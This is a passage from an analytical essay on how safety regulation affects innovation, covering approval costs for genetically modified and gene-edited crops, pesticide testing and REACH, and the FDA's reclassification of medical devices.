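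Restrictions on public funding are also better suited to ethical objections than to physical dangers. They let taxpayers who think destroying embryos is wrong avoid paying for it, even if private clinics continue to do it. If the research had threatened public health, moving it from a federally funded university to a private laboratory would have left the danger in place and given the government less power to inspect the work.

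## Genetically modified crops: the cost of approval and who can pay it

Unlike the American and British rules on embryo research, which mainly determined who could pay for experiments, rules on genetically modified crops (plants whose DNA scientists have altered in the laboratory) mainly determine what a developer must prove before selling any seed. The developer pays for the proof, and much of this compliance cost is fixed. Large companies have kept paying it for maize, soybeans, cotton and canola (a type of oilseed rape). Universities and small firms have developed dozens of other modified crops but sold almost none of them.

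### What a developer must submit

Up to three American agencies review a modified crop. *Regulatory Barriers to the Development of Innovative Agricultural Biotechnology by Small Businesses* (McHughen, Bradford, Carter and colleagues, 2018) describes how the agencies divide the work. The Department of Agriculture assesses whether the plant could become a pest. The Food and Drug Administration compares food from the plant with ordinary food, checking especially for toxins, allergens and changes in nutrition. This review is officially voluntary, but every modified crop on the American market has gone through it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviews plants that make their own pesticide, such as "Bt" crops, which carry a bacterial gene for a protein that kills certain insects.

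Phillips and Williams (2023), in *A Meta-Analysis of GM Crops Regulatory Approval Costs*, list the usual evidence for approval. Developers describe the inserted DNA, compare the plant's composition with that of unmodified plants, feed it to rats for 90 days, test for allergens and run feeding trials on farm animals. They also grow the plant in field trials to see how far its pollen spreads and whether it harms other species. Some of these tests address a known danger. In 1996, researchers showed that a gene from the Brazil nut could carry the nut's allergen into another plant.

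As with the recombinant DNA guidelines, the technique used to make a crop triggers the review. McHughen and colleagues give the example of a gene for disease resistance that breeders moved from wild rice into cultivated rice, once by ordinary crossing and once by genetic engineering. The two plants had the same traits. The engineered one needed extensive approvals because it also contained a fragment of DNA from a plant virus, and its developers shelved it. The crossed one needed no review, and farmers in India and Bangladesh grew it on more than five million acres.

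In the European Union, the European Food Safety Authority assesses each application, and then the member states vote. According to Lubieniechi, Van Eenennaam and Smyth, in *Regulation of animal and plant agricultural biotechnology*, a proposal needs the support of 55 percent of the states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. An authorisation lasts ten years. Sellers must label food that contains more than 0.9 percent of authorised genetically modified material, and the EU allows no trace of an unauthorised crop. Since 2015, member states have been able to ban the cultivation of a crop that the EU has approved.

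The EU has authorised many modified crops for import as food or animal feed but very few for cultivation. By 2018 farmers could legally grow only one, an insect-resistant maize called MON810 that the EU had approved in 1998. European rules also affect American developers, because a company that sells seed for an export crop needs approval in the countries that will buy the harvest.

### The industry's estimates

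The best-known cost figures come from two surveys of seed companies for CropLife International, their trade federation. ISAAA's *Getting a Biotech Crop to Market* (2011) summarises the first, which covered six companies and traits (new properties such as insect resistance) introduced between 2008 and 2012. AgroPages' *How long and how much* (2022) summarises the second, which covered BASF, Bayer, Corteva and Syngenta. Both sets of figures are for a trait in a major crop, approved for cultivation in two countries and for import in at least five.

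| | Traits introduced 2008–2012 | 2022 study |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for regulators | $17.9 million | $32.9 million |
| Registration and regulatory affairs | $17.2 million | $10.3 million |
| Regulatory total | $35.1 million (25.8%) | $43.2 million (37.6%) |
| All other costs | $100.9 million | $71.8 million |
| Total cost | $136 million | $115 million |
| Time from discovery to sale | 13.1 years | 16.5 years |

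Regulatory costs rose by $8.1 million, or 23 percent. All of the increase came from testing, while registration costs fell. Regulation's share of the total cost rose much faster because discovering and developing a trait had become cheaper. If regulatory costs had stayed at $35.1 million, their share would still have risen to about 33 percent.

AgroPages also reports that the regulatory phase took 51.1 percent of the time, but this is a share of the combined length of all seven stages, not of the 16.5 years. *Genome Editing, R&D, and Heterogeneous Regulatory Regimes* (Beghin, This and Jones, 2024) reproduces the length of each stage. The stages add up to 400 months, or more than 33 years, because several overlap. The two regulatory stages account for 205 of those months, up from 86 in the earlier survey. Breeding and field testing, which the surveys do not count as regulatory, also lengthened,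 from 37 months to 79, so regulation may not explain all of the extra 3.4 years.

The companies that supplied these figures want lighter rules, which gives them a reason to overstate the costs, and outsiders cannot check the figures because firms keep their approval costs secret. Phillips and Williams suggest that firms see skill in dealing with regulators as an advantage over their rivals. The figures could also be too low, since earlier stages such as field testing produce some of the evidence that regulators require. As with NuScale's $500 million, nobody has separated out the cost of tests that a careful company would run anyway. Advocates also sometimes confuse approval costs with total project costs. Lubieniechi and colleagues write that approval costs have passed $100 million, but in the survey they cite, that is the cost of the whole project.

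Phillips and Williams reviewed 49 estimates by academic economists, mostly from before 2010. The estimated cost of approving one trait in one market averaged $7.8 million and ranged from $53,000 to $14.8 million. At that average, approval in seven markets would cost about $55 million, which they consider broadly consistent with the industry's figure of $35.1 million.

The agreement is weaker than it looks. The estimates for insect-resistant maize are the same in Australia, China, Japan and the Philippines, about $6.6 million to $14.5 million, and all come from one 2007 study. Separate reviews in four countries are unlikely to cost exactly the same. The figures more likely describe a single set of tests that a company can submit everywhere, so multiplying by seven would count the same tests several times. Phillips and Williams concede that the estimates may not be independent and that applying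 in several markets at once should save money.

Their review is more persuasive about delay. In a study of the Philippines, quadrupling the cash cost of approval reduced the net benefits of four modified crops by 1 to 7 percent. A three-year delay reduced the benefits of insect-resistant rice by 34 percent and those of a virus-resistant tomato by 93 percent. In India, a two-year delay in approving Bt cotton cost farmers more than $100 million.

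### Which crops can carry the cost

The economist Erik Lichtenberg predicted the effect on small crops early. In *Costs of Regulating Transgenic Pest-Protected Plants* (2000), he estimated that a full set of EPA tests could add $2.8 million to the cost of a pest-resistant plant. The developer would need about $620,000 more in sales every year to break even. Breeding a new strawberry or raspberry in a public programme cost about $200,000, so testing could cost fourteen times as much as breeding. A new wheat variety cost $2.8 million to $3 million to breed, so the same tests would have roughly doubled the total cost.

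Phillips and Williams suggest, as an illustration, that a company might earn $10 a year for each hectare planted with its trait. American farmers plant roughly 32 million hectares of maize, so a trait on a tenth of that area would earn $32 million a year and repay regulatory costs of $43.2 million, the industry's later figure, in about 16 months. A trait in a crop that covers 10,000 hectares would earn at most $100,000 a year and take 432 years to repay the same costs. If that trait needed approval in only one country, at a cost of $500,000, it would take five years. Export approvals are therefore much of the reason that a company could not recover its regulatory costs on a small crop.

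Few regulators have rejected a modified crop outright on safety grounds. According to Phillips and Williams, companies often do not apply for approval where the market is too small. They name at least 40 maize-growing countries where a company would be unlikely to recover the cost of even the cheapest approval within ten years.

Farmers planted 202 million hectares of modified crops in 2022, according to the *Global GM Crop Area Review* (2023). Lubieniechi and colleagues report that four crops made up more than 98 percent of the area in 2019. Multinational companies developed 90 percent of the modified crops approved in Argentina and 89 percent of the 147 plants with new traits approved in Canada, which regulates such plants whatever technique produced them. Smaller companies developed 15 of the other 16 Canadian plants, and public breeders developed one.

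Some of this concentration would have happened without any safety rules. In 1994, when nearly all breeding was conventional, private companies employed the equivalent of 510 doctoral-level scientists on maize and 9 on potatoes, according to Lichtenberg. Farmers buy new maize seed every year, which makes maize breeding profitable. One company controlled most American cotton seed before Monsanto, the leading developer of modified crops, entered that market.

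Disease resistance is a better comparison because breeders can add it to the same crop with or without genetic engineering. McHughen and colleagues count only three engineered disease-resistant crops with EPA approval (papaya, plum and potato), whereas conventional breeders have released many disease-resistant varieties without any review before sale. Market size cannot explain that gap, although public distrust of engineered food might explain part of it.

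### Papaya, flax and plum

Public researchers did much of the early work on modified crops, and some of their products were among the first on the market. In 1996 and 1997, American regulators cleared a papaya that resists a damaging virus, and it raised growers' yields. The University of Saskatchewan developed a flax for contaminated soil, but the flax was on sale only briefly. More recently, Department of Agriculture scientists took a virus-resistant plum through American review, but it was still not on sale by 2018. McHughen and colleagues found no other case of American regulators approving a crop from a public institution in the United States or Canada.

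A public team got the papaya, a small crop, through the American system under the same three-agency framework that was still in place twenty years later. A requirement for prior approval therefore does not by itself exclude universities. But the team applied when developers were submitting less evidence and had fewer foreign regulators to satisfy, so its success is weak evidence of what a university could afford now.

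Public institutions and small companies continued to research small crops and have tested almost a thousand modified lines in American fields. Taxpayers paid for much of this work, but research grants rarely cover an approval that costs millions and produces little to publish. Approval costs therefore kept results off the market more than they reduced early research.

McHughen and colleagues blame regulation almost entirely. One of them came from a small fruit company that would benefit from lighter rules. The plum passed its review and still went unsold, which suggests that growers or buyers can be an obstacle too. Breeders also face a practical difficulty, according to Lubieniechi and colleagues, because they need separate space for modified and conventional plants.

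Public developers have done better where governments helped. Farmers in Bangladesh grow a publicly developed insect-resistant aubergine, and farmers in Nigeria and Ghana can grow a modified cowpea. The aubergine covered only about 30,000 hectares in 2022, too small an area to interest a multinational. China and India subsidise the approval costs of government research institutes. A funder that wants crops grown on small areas to reach farmers could also include approval costs in its research budget.

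### Did Europe's safety research win approvals?

Between 1985 and 2010, the EU spent more than €270 million on research into the safety of genetically modified organisms, according to McHughen and colleagues. The scientists found no evidence that modification increased the risk. The research cost about as much as taking six traits through regulatory review, based on the costs in the 2022 survey and treating a euro as roughly a dollar.

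This case is an unusually clear test of whether safety research leads regulators to allow a technology. The government paid for the studies, so critics could not dismiss them as company science. The results were reassuring, and the same government controlled approvals.

Growing modified crops in the EU did not become easier. The EU suspended approvals from 1999 to 2003, more than a decade into the programme, and the World Trade Organization later ruled the suspension illegal. Since 2000 the EU has approved only one new modified crop for cultivation, a BASF potato, after a 13-year review. BASF withdrew it after two years of limited production. In 2015, five years after the programme's final results, the EU gave member states the power to ban approved crops.

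The approval procedure requires a separate assessment of each crop, so general evidence about safety had little effect. Even if research finds that modification is not dangerous in itself, the next application needs the same tests. Once the assessors are satisfied, governments, which answer to voters, make the decision. NIH, by contrast, could exempt whole classes of recombinant DNA experiments.

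Import approvals did continue, but the research may not be the reason, because European livestock farmers depend on imported maize and soybeans, most of which are modified. The programme was still useful as safety research, since it could have found a serious hazard and it gave the public evidence that did not come from the companies. It was a poor investment for anyone who expected it to lead to modified crops being grown in Europe.

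The same problem exists worldwide. Lubieniechi and colleagues count 4,485 official risk assessments of modified crops since 1992, all of which found the crops no riskier than comparable conventional ones. Regulators probably learned a good deal from the first few hundred, but by the four-thousandth, most of the money was going to compliance work.

### Other reasons for Europe's decline

European research on modified crops fell by 90 percent between 2010 and 2016, according to Lubieniechi and colleagues, and in 2017 only five member states hosted field trials. Testbiotech (2022), a German group critical of genetic engineering, reported that 2021 was the first year in which companies filed no new applications to import modified plants into the EU. Lubieniechi and colleagues also report that the EU's share of world agricultural research investment fell from a third in 1995 to less than 8 percent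 in 2013. Their source is an industry page about chemical pesticides, so these figures are weak evidence about modified crops.

The timing suggests that regulation was not the only cause of the steep fall in research. The EU's main rules dated from 1990 and took their later form between 2001 and 2003, well before the fall. Companies may have lost hope only after years of failed applications, but they also had other problems. Food scares in the late 1990s had made Europeans suspicious of their food, and environmental groups campaigned hard against modified crops. In 2010 protesters at Colmar, France, destroyed a trial of modified grapevines that had taken five years of work and cost €1 million.

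Opponents of the technology give shoppers much of the credit for the near-absence of modified crops in Europe, which GMWatch's *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation* attributes to "opposition from consumers and the market". Both these campaigners and the critics of regulation who blame the rules have an obvious reason to favor their own explanation. Retailers probably strengthened the effect of consumer opposition. Because the law requires a label, a supermarket that expects customers to avoid modified food can refuse to stock it, and farmers then have little reason to plant it even if allowed.

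Public opinion and regulation also influence each other, so their effects are hard to separate. Governments vote against modified crops partly because their citizens dislike them, and a long political fight over each approval can make people more suspicious. One exception is Spain, where farmers have grown MON810 since 1998 and obtained higher yields. Some European farmers will evidently plant a modified crop if it is legal and useful, so consumer rejection cannot be the whole explanation. For food sold directly to shoppers, though, cheaper approval alone would probably have changed little.

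Patents explain less of the difference between Europe and America, since companies hold them on both continents, but they help explain why small developers struggle everywhere. Lichtenberg warned in 2000 that a few firms might control the genes and the methods for inserting them. A university that cannot license these has no product to submit for approval, however little approval costs.

### Gene-edited crops

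Gene editing changes a plant's DNA at a chosen point, often without leaving any DNA from another species. Conventional breeding could also have produced some of these plants. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that gene-edited plants still fell under the law on genetically modified organisms.

Beghin and colleagues modelled what this costs an investor. They compared the same edited plant under two sets of rules, one treating it as a modified organism and the other as an ordinary variety. For each they calculated

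present value = sum over all years *t* of (*B* × *P*ₜ − *C*ₜ) ÷ 1.04ᵗ

where *B* is the plant's potential annual revenue, *P*ₜ the share of the market that has adopted it, which levels off at one half, and *C*ₜ the cost in year *t*. Dividing by 1.04ᵗ makes later money worth 4 percent less for each year of waiting.

| Case | Cost, lighter rules | Cost, strict rules | Break-even *B*, lighter | Break-even *B*, strict |
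|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical crop, from a survey of experts | $10.5 million | $20.5 million | $1.37 million | $3.41 million |
| Major crop, from the 2022 industry survey | $62.2 million | $115 million | $11.26 million | $31.06 million |
| French wine grape | $2.6 million | $4.6 million | $0.64 million | $1.72 million |

When future spending is discounted, strict rules raise costs by 63 to 76 percent, but they raise the revenue needed to break even by a factor of about 2.5 to 2.8 because they also delay sales. For the typical crop, the discounted cost rises from $9.37 million to $16.52 million, a factor of 1.76. Because sales start later and grow more slowly, each $1 million of potential annual revenue is worth a total of $4.85 million today, compared with $6.83 million under the lighter rules. That adds a further factor of 1.41, and 1.76 × 1.41 is about 2.5. A company that expected $2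 million a year would go ahead under the lighter rules and drop the project under the strict ones.

The model probably exaggerates the effect of the rules. It assumes that buyers accept a plant more slowly when the law classifies it as genetically modified, although some would distrust an edited plant whatever its legal status. In the industry case, it also halves the cost of breeding and field testing under the lighter rules, from $29 million to $14.5 million, partly because editing is more precise. But the plant is edited in both scenarios, so the saving from editing should appear in both. Halving the cost in both would cut the undiscounted cost gap from 85 percent to 62 percent.

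These calculations are about hypothetical projects, and nobody has yet measured how much investment followed a change in the rules. McHughen and colleagues cite a count of about 30 engineered plants that had avoided the Department of Agriculture's review by 2016. Developers clearly used the lighter route when they could, but they might have gone ahead with some of those plants even if review had been required.

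The EU changed its law on 17 June 2026, when Parliament and the member states adopted Regulation 2026/1388, which the European Commission had proposed in July 2023. The regulation creates two categories of edited plant. Category 1 covers plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could have produced. These plants are exempt from the rules on modified organisms once officials have verified that they qualify. Category 2 covers plants with more complex changes, which still need a risk assessment and authorisation. Crops with genes from unrelated species, which the EU's €270 million research programme had found no riskier than others, stay under the old law.

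Parliament insisted that plants that tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides be excluded from category 1, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*, a repost of Parliament's press release. Nearly all genetically modified crops now grown worldwide have one or both of these traits. The law therefore steers money towards other traits, such as resistance to drought or disease, by making them cheaper to bring to market.

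Patents will partly determine whether small breeders benefit. Testbiotech (2023) found that Corteva had filed nearly 100 patent applications on gene-edited plants by the end of 2022 and Bayer more than 60. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* (2026) reports that the new law rules out patents on traits that occur in nature and protects farmers' right to save and replant seed. A small company may still need a licence for the editing method.

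The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will not apply until 17 July 2028, and edited plants remain under the old rules until then. The Commission still has to specify what information breeders must submit to prove that a plant belongs in category 1. GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* reports that Slovakia has challenged the regulation before the Court of Justice, and that a group led by German organic breeders has challenged it before the EU's General Court. A breeder who starts editing a grapevine now has 19 years of work ahead even under the lighter rules, and doesn't know whether the courts will uphold those rules.

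## Pesticides and industrial chemicals: research budgets spent on testing

American pesticide companies regularly told their trade association how they divided their research money, so economists can see how spending changed as the rules grew stricter. Health and environmental testing rose from 14 percent of the companies' research budgets in 1970 to 47 percent in 1989, according to *Innovation and Regulation in the Pesticide Industry*, a 1998 study by Department of Agriculture economists Ollinger and Fernandez-Cornejo. Over the same two decades, the time needed to develop a pesticide rose from seven years to eleven, and companies introduced fewer new ones. The European Union later required similar evidence about ordinary industrial chemicals, but there is much less data on what happened to research there.

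### What companies had to test

Congress first required companies to register pesticides in the 1940s. In 1972 it told the EPA, which had taken over registration in 1970, to consider long-term illness as well as immediate poisoning, and harm to fish and wildlife. The agency also had to bring older pesticides up to the new standard and could withdraw any that posed unreasonable risks. By the 1990s a company might have to run up to seventy types of test.

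Most of the testing money goes to a few long studies. EPA (2026) lists a cost of about $5,700 for testing whether a single swallowed dose poisons rats. A cancer study in rats and mice costs $2.3 million, a long-term feeding study in dogs $1.1 million, and a study of fertility over several generations of rats $560,000. An older National Academies text put the entire set of toxicology tests at $30,000 to $50,000 in dollars of the time.

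The first cancer study of a new chemical is safety research as well as compliance work, so the 47 percent doesn't measure waste. That figure also includes tests that companies would have run without a rule, since farmers care somewhat about their own safety.

A rise in testing's share of research budgets also does not prove that companies cut back their search for new products. Suppose a company spent 100 on research in 1970, with 14 going to testing and 86 to everything else. If its budget had grown to about 162 by 1989, it could spend 47 percent on testing and still have 86 for everything else. An earlier study cited by Ollinger and Fernandez-Cornejo found that regulation raised total research spending, so at least some of the money for testing was new.

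### Fewer new pesticides

| | 1972–76 | 1985–89 |
|---|---|---|
| New pesticides | 46 | 30 |
| With at least one listed toxic effect | 27 | 18 |
| With chronic health effects | 6 | 1 |
| New registrations for vegetables and other minor crops | 62 | 15 |

The last row is larger than the first because a company can register one pesticide for several crops. Registrations for maize and other major crops hardly changed.

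To separate regulation from other influences, Ollinger and Fernandez-Cornejo counted the new active ingredients that each of the twenty largest companies registered in each year from 1972 to 1991. This gave them 388 observations. Their model explains the count by the company's research spending over the preceding years, its market share and recent growth, whether it had entered from abroad, the growth of the industry, and how strict regulation was. They measured strictness in three ways, to check that the answer did not depend on the choice:

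| Measure of regulation | Change in new registrations after a 10 percent rise |
|---|---|
| The EPA's own estimate of what the required tests cost | about −20 percent |
| Testing as a share of the industry's research spending | −15 percent |
| Staff in the EPA's pesticide office | about −16 percent |

Because the model holds a company's research budget constant, these figures are a direct estimate of crowding out.

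The estimates are less certain than the 388 observations suggest. Every company faced the same rules, so strictness varies only from year to year, and the data cover only twenty years. Anything else that made new pesticides scarcer over that period could be mistaken for an effect of regulation. Changes in the market may be one such cause, since herbicide sales nearly quadrupled between 1966 and 1976 and then levelled off in the 1980s. The model accounts for industry growth only roughly. When Ollinger and Fernandez-Cornejo split the period in half, they found the effect in 1972–81 but no reliable effect in 1982–91.

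### What the 5 percent refers to

The study's summary reports a result from a second model, in which a 10 percent rise in testing costs, about $1.5 million per pesticide, was associated with a 5 percent fall in the number of *more toxic* pesticides. These are products with the worst rating for immediate poisoning, with chronic health effects, or with a risk to fish or wildlife. The 5 percent figure applies only to these products, and the first model put the effect on all new pesticides at 15 to 20 percent.

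The second model explains what share of new pesticides are less toxic. Suppose companies would have introduced 100 pesticides, 60 of them more toxic and 40 less. A 5 percent fall in the more toxic group moves three pesticides to the less toxic group, leaving 57 and 43. If the total then drops by 15 percent, companies introduce about 48 of the more toxic pesticides and 37 of the less toxic ones, so farmers get fewer new products of both kinds.

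I would not put much weight on the exact size of this shift.

The second model has only 18 yearly observations, each a four-year average, so neighbouring values overlap. The raw counts are also less encouraging than the study's text. Ollinger and Fernandez-Cornejo write that pesticides with chronic effects fell from 22 to 6 percent of new products, but those percentages match the shares among only the new products with toxic effects, six of 27 and later one of 18. Among all new pesticides, the share with chronic effects fell from 13 to 3 percent, while the share with any listed toxic effect stayed at about 60 percent. Chronic effects did become rarer, but a drop from six products to one could be partly due to chance.

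Other evidence also suggests that research changed direction. After the EPA banned DDT and similar chemicals that linger in the environment, companies stopped developing such products and looked for ones that break down quickly. An earlier version of the study, *Innovation and Regulation in the Pesticide Industry* (1995), estimated that changing the toxicity of one new pesticide cost the industry about $29 million in testing. Whether that is expensive depends on how widely farmers would have sprayed the more toxic product.

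### The retreat from minor crops

The fall in registrations for minor crops from 62 to 15 fits the fixed-cost argument, which also applies to approval costs for modified crops. DTN Progressive Farmer's *The Price of New Chemistry* (2016) quotes an industry analyst as saying that companies generally look for a chemical that will earn $150 million a year, which few vegetables could support.

Ollinger and Fernandez-Cornejo tested this link too, but called the result preliminary and put it in a footnote. In a longer report, *Regulation, Innovation, and Market Structure in the U.S. Pesticide Industry* (1995), they concluded that regulation also favoured large companies over small ones. The number of companies doing substantial pesticide research fell from 33 to 19 between 1972 and 1989.

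### From $152 million to $307 million

A new pesticide introduced in 2020–23 cost an average of $307 million and took 11.4 years to bring to market. These latest figures come from a survey of the major manufacturers by the consultancy AgbioInvestor for CropLife International (Seed Today, 2026). *Innovation Crisis?* (Whitmore, 2026) compares them with those from earlier industry surveys. The table adds a breakdown from those earlier surveys, with the figures for 2010–14 calculated from later percentage changes.

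| Period | Discovery research ($ million) | Development and registration ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 72 | 80 | 152 |
| 2000 | 94 | 90 | 184 |
| 2005–08 | 85 | 171 | 256 |
| 2010–14 | about 107 | about 179 | 286 |
| 2014–19 | 127 | 175 | 301 |
| 2020–23 | 133 | 174 | 307 |

Whitmore writes that costs have more than doubled since the 1990s. But an industry study from 2013 already gave $152 million for 1995, so the older figures haven't been adjusted for inflation. American consumer prices rose by roughly 85 percent between 1995 and the early 2020s, which would make $152 million about $281 million. After inflation, a new pesticide costs perhaps 9 percent more than in 1995, and less than in 2005–08.

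The table shows that discovery costs have risen by about $26 million since 2010–14, while the costs of everything after discovery have fallen by about $5 million. If the surveys drew the line between the phases in the same place, discovery accounts for the recent increase, although the industry blames regulators. Bueno (2026), in *Crop protection R&D costs climb to $307M*, reports that the largest rises since 2014 came from data requirements and more complex submissions, not from laboratory discovery. The complaint has some basis, because AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Publishes ‘Cost of New Agrochemical Product Discovery Development and Registration’* shows that registration costs rose by a quarter, to $41.8 million, between 2010–14 and 2014–19. However, development costs fell by more than registration costs rose. The total time also fell, from 12.3 years to 11.4.

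The big jump in development costs came between 2000 and 2005–08. Phillips McDougall's *R&D trends in Crop Protection* (2012) itemises the spending. Toxicology, environmental studies and registration together rose from $54 million in 1995 to $92 million in 2005–08, but were about 36 percent of the total in both periods. Field trials grew faster, from $18 million to $54 million. Some field trials measure residues on food for regulators, so regulatory work accounted for at least that 36 percent share.

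Testing alone also does not easily explain the number of new products. According to Phillips McDougall's *R&D trends for chemical crop protection products* (2013), a study for the European pesticide industry, companies worldwide introduced 123 new active ingredients in the 1980s and 128 in the 1990s, when testing had already taken nearly half of American research budgets. The count for 2005–14 was 73, including products still in development. By then, mergers and departures had halved the number of companies doing this research, and the leading firms were spending more on seeds than on chemicals.

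The same study says that Europe's share of crop protection research fell from 33.3 percent in the 1980s to 7.7 percent, and attributes the fall partly to harsh EU rules. The 7.7 percent is an estimate rather than measured spending, calculated by multiplying chemical research spending by the share of new ingredients aimed at Europe, then dividing by a total that includes genetically modified seeds. Without the seeds, Europe's share is 16.4 percent, still about half the 1980s figure.

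### REACH: no data, no market

In 2007 the EU began to apply REACH, which stands for Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency. To register the substance and be allowed to sell it, the company must submit information on its hazards, uses and safe handling. Registration requires a company to supply evidence, whereas an American pesticide company must also persuade the regulator that its product is acceptable. Stricter controls apply only to the most worrying chemicals, which may need specific authorisation or be banned.

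Under REACH, companies had until 2010, 2013 or 2018 to register chemicals already on the market, depending largely on the quantity. Companies registering the same substance share data and costs. The 2013 round covered 2,998 substances and cost about €459 million, or roughly €153,000 each, according to the European Commission's *Monitoring the Impacts of REACH on Innovation, Competitiveness and SMEs* (2015). REACH exempts substances that companies use only for research, within limits, so the burden falls mainly on the substances they sell.

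### What firms said and what they patented

In a 2012 Commission survey, 63 percent of respondents said that REACH could divert resources from truly innovative research. The president of Cefic, the European chemical industry's association, cited the figure in a speech reported in CHEManager's *Cefic Leader Concerned REACH Stifles Innovation*. The figure reflects what firms thought might happen, and they had an interest in saying so.

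In the Commission's later study, covering 2010 to 2013, nearly half of the firms had moved research resources to compliance work, and about a third said that their products took longer to reach the market. Yet 26 percent of the 1,076 firms in a telephone survey reported more research activity, and 10 percent in a smaller online survey reported larger research budgets. These answers can all be true, because a firm may move one chemist to paperwork and hire another to find a substitute for a restricted substance. None of the figures measures the size of the change, so a company that moved one chemist counts the same as one that moved fifty.

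Patents offer a check that does not depend on firms' opinions. Ghisetti and Quatraro (2015), in *Regulatory push-pull effects on innovation*, studied 288 firms in Belgium, France, Germany, Italy and Spain that had registered chemicals for use in food production. They compared each firm's average patent applications in the years before and after REACH took effect, using both 2007 and 2008 as the dividing line. Total and chemical patents were lower afterwards. But European chemical patents had been declining since 2000, and Ghisetti and Quatraro found no significant change in total, chemical or environmental patents after removing that trend.

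This is weak evidence that REACH had no effect. The law covered every European chemical firm, so there was no comparison group, and the data stop in 2011, when most of the registration deadlines were still to come. The firms were also large. They had filed about 895,000 patent applications since 1990, an average of more than 3,000 each, and could afford registration costs that might have stopped a small company's research.

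### Testing the Porter hypothesis

The European Commission's *Commission General Report on the operation of REACH* (2018) lists greater innovation and competitiveness among the law's aims. This resembles the Porter hypothesis, the economist Michael Porter's claim that strict, well-designed environmental rules can prompt innovation that repays the cost of complying. Ashford and Heaton made part of this argument earlier in *Regulation and Technological Innovation in the Chemical Industry* (1983), noting that most successful innovations respond to customer demand and that a rule can create demand in much the same way. They also pointed out that American chemical companies' research had been shrinking relative to sales well before the period of heavy regulation.

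The first of the hypothesis's two claims has some support. Pesticide companies looked for chemicals that break down faster, and firms told the Commission's researchers that REACH's lists of suspect substances helped them decide where to direct long-term research. The patent data show no surge, but a company can replace a chemical with a known alternative without inventing anything.

The evidence that innovation repays the cost is much weaker. Ollinger and Fernandez-Cornejo cite research in which farmers responded at least seventeen times as strongly to a pesticide's effectiveness as to its safety, so a safer product earns its maker little extra. Many firms said that their new research under REACH served only to comply with the law and had not given customers better products. Two thirds saw no effect on their international competitiveness, which is also evidence against the gloomier predictions.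 Ujaczki and Backmann (2025) work for the drug company Roche and want simpler rules, but even so, *Change of tides in European chemical legislation* attributes the plant closures since 2022 mainly to Europe's energy costs.

A rule can fail this test and still be worth having. Porter's claim is about the companies' own finances, but a less poisonous pesticide mostly benefits farm workers, wildlife and people who drink the water.

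### Less research or different research

A rule can reduce research, redirect it, or do both. In the 2026 pesticide survey, biological products such as microbes that attack pests rose from 7 percent of research spending in 2019 to 10 percent in 2023. Food Industry Network's *Getting new pesticides to market still a long and expensive process* reports that spending on conventional chemicals fell by 9.3 percent over the same period. If those two categories make up the whole budget, the increase for biologicals offset only about a quarter of the decrease for chemicals, so more research spending was cut than redirected. Both regulation and weak markets may have contributed to the cut.

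A rule that shifts the market towards safer products is working if the harm it prevents outweighs the value of the products people lose. REACH led companies to withdraw chemicals with worrying hazards, and also chemicals that sold too little to justify the cost of registration. Withdrawing the hazardous chemicals serves the law's purpose if the substitutes are safer. Withdrawing a harmless chemical because few people buy it is a loss, though both kinds of withdrawal look the same in the statistics.

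Counts of new products also leave out what people use instead. A vegetable grower who cannot get a new pesticide may keep spraying an old one, which may be more harmful. The 1972 law addressed this risk by requiring companies to retest older pesticides, which took more money from their research budgets. To judge the result, researchers would need to know how much of each pesticide farmers used and who was exposed to it, and neither registrations nor patents include that information.

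## Medical devices: what happened when approval rules were relaxed

Rules on pesticides and chemicals grew stricter for a whole industry at once, so economists had no unregulated companies to use for comparison. American medical device rules allow a better test because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates each type of device separately and has sometimes relaxed the rules for one type while leaving them in place for similar ones.

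### Three classes of device

Congress gave the FDA broad authority over devices in 1976, after a contraceptive called the Dalkon Shield injured several thousand women. The agency sorts types of devices into three classes by risk.

| Class | Example | Usual requirement before sale | Average cost | Share of device types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (low risk) | Tongue depressor | Register the facility | No estimate | 41% |
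| II (moderate risk) | Infusion pump | Show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale | $24 million | 56% |
| III (high risk) | Coronary stent | Show that the device is safe and effective, generally with clinical trials | $75 million | 2% |

A device unlike anything on the market normally starts in Class III, because nobody knows its risks. Since 1997 its maker has been able to ask for a lower class.

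The cost figures come from a 2010 survey in which 204 companies, most of them at an early stage, reported what they had spent because of the FDA. Bringing a Class III device from concept to approval cost $94 million on average, and the companies attributed about 80 percent of that to the FDA. As with NuScale's licensing bill, part of this money paid for research, since the largest expense was the main clinical trial. The companies also had an interest in reporting high costs. Young firms seeking their first approval may spend more than experienced ones, so the averages might not apply to the whole industry.

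### How Rogers compared devices

In *Regulating the Innovators*, the economist Rogers (2025) studied two kinds of change in how the FDA classifies devices. The FDA moved 12 types of device from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, including soft contact lenses, spinal fusion implants and digital mammography machines. In 1996 and 1998 it also moved about 120 types from Class II to Class I, such as hospital beds and ventilator tubing.

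If companies had known a change was coming, they might have delayed projects until it arrived, which would make its effect look larger than it was. Rogers argues that they could rarely predict the timing. The FDA took about ten years to reclassify daily-wear contact lenses because the evidence it needed was in manufacturers' confidential applications. It reclassified an artificial blood vessel because Congress had told it to settle the status of old devices. For the moves to Class I, it scored devices largely on past deaths and injuries and did not publish the cutoff in advance.

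Rogers left out cases in which a company had asked for the approval rules to be relaxed. In those cases, patent filings jumped in the year of the announcement, and the long-run increase was more than twice as large. Companies probably ask when they have something ready to sell, so including these cases would have overstated the effect of deregulation.

Rogers compared the relaxed devices with three other groups:

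- device types with similar numbers of patents and new firms beforehand, which the FDA never reclassified
- devices with similar uses and risks, such as extended-wear contact lenses, which stayed in Class III when daily-wear lenses moved
- devices that the FDA relaxed only after the period under study

Rogers prefers the first group. The estimated effect is the change in the relaxed devices minus the change in the comparison devices over the same years. Both sets of devices had followed similar trends before the rules changed, which makes the comparison more believable.

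### More patents and more companies

The table shows Rogers's main results for innovation, using the preferred comparison group. All figures are averages per device type per year.

| Change | Outcome | Before | Estimated increase | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class III to II | Patent filings | 8.25 | 11.62 | 141% |
| Class III to II | New devices submitted to the FDA | 0.95 | 3.00 | 316% |
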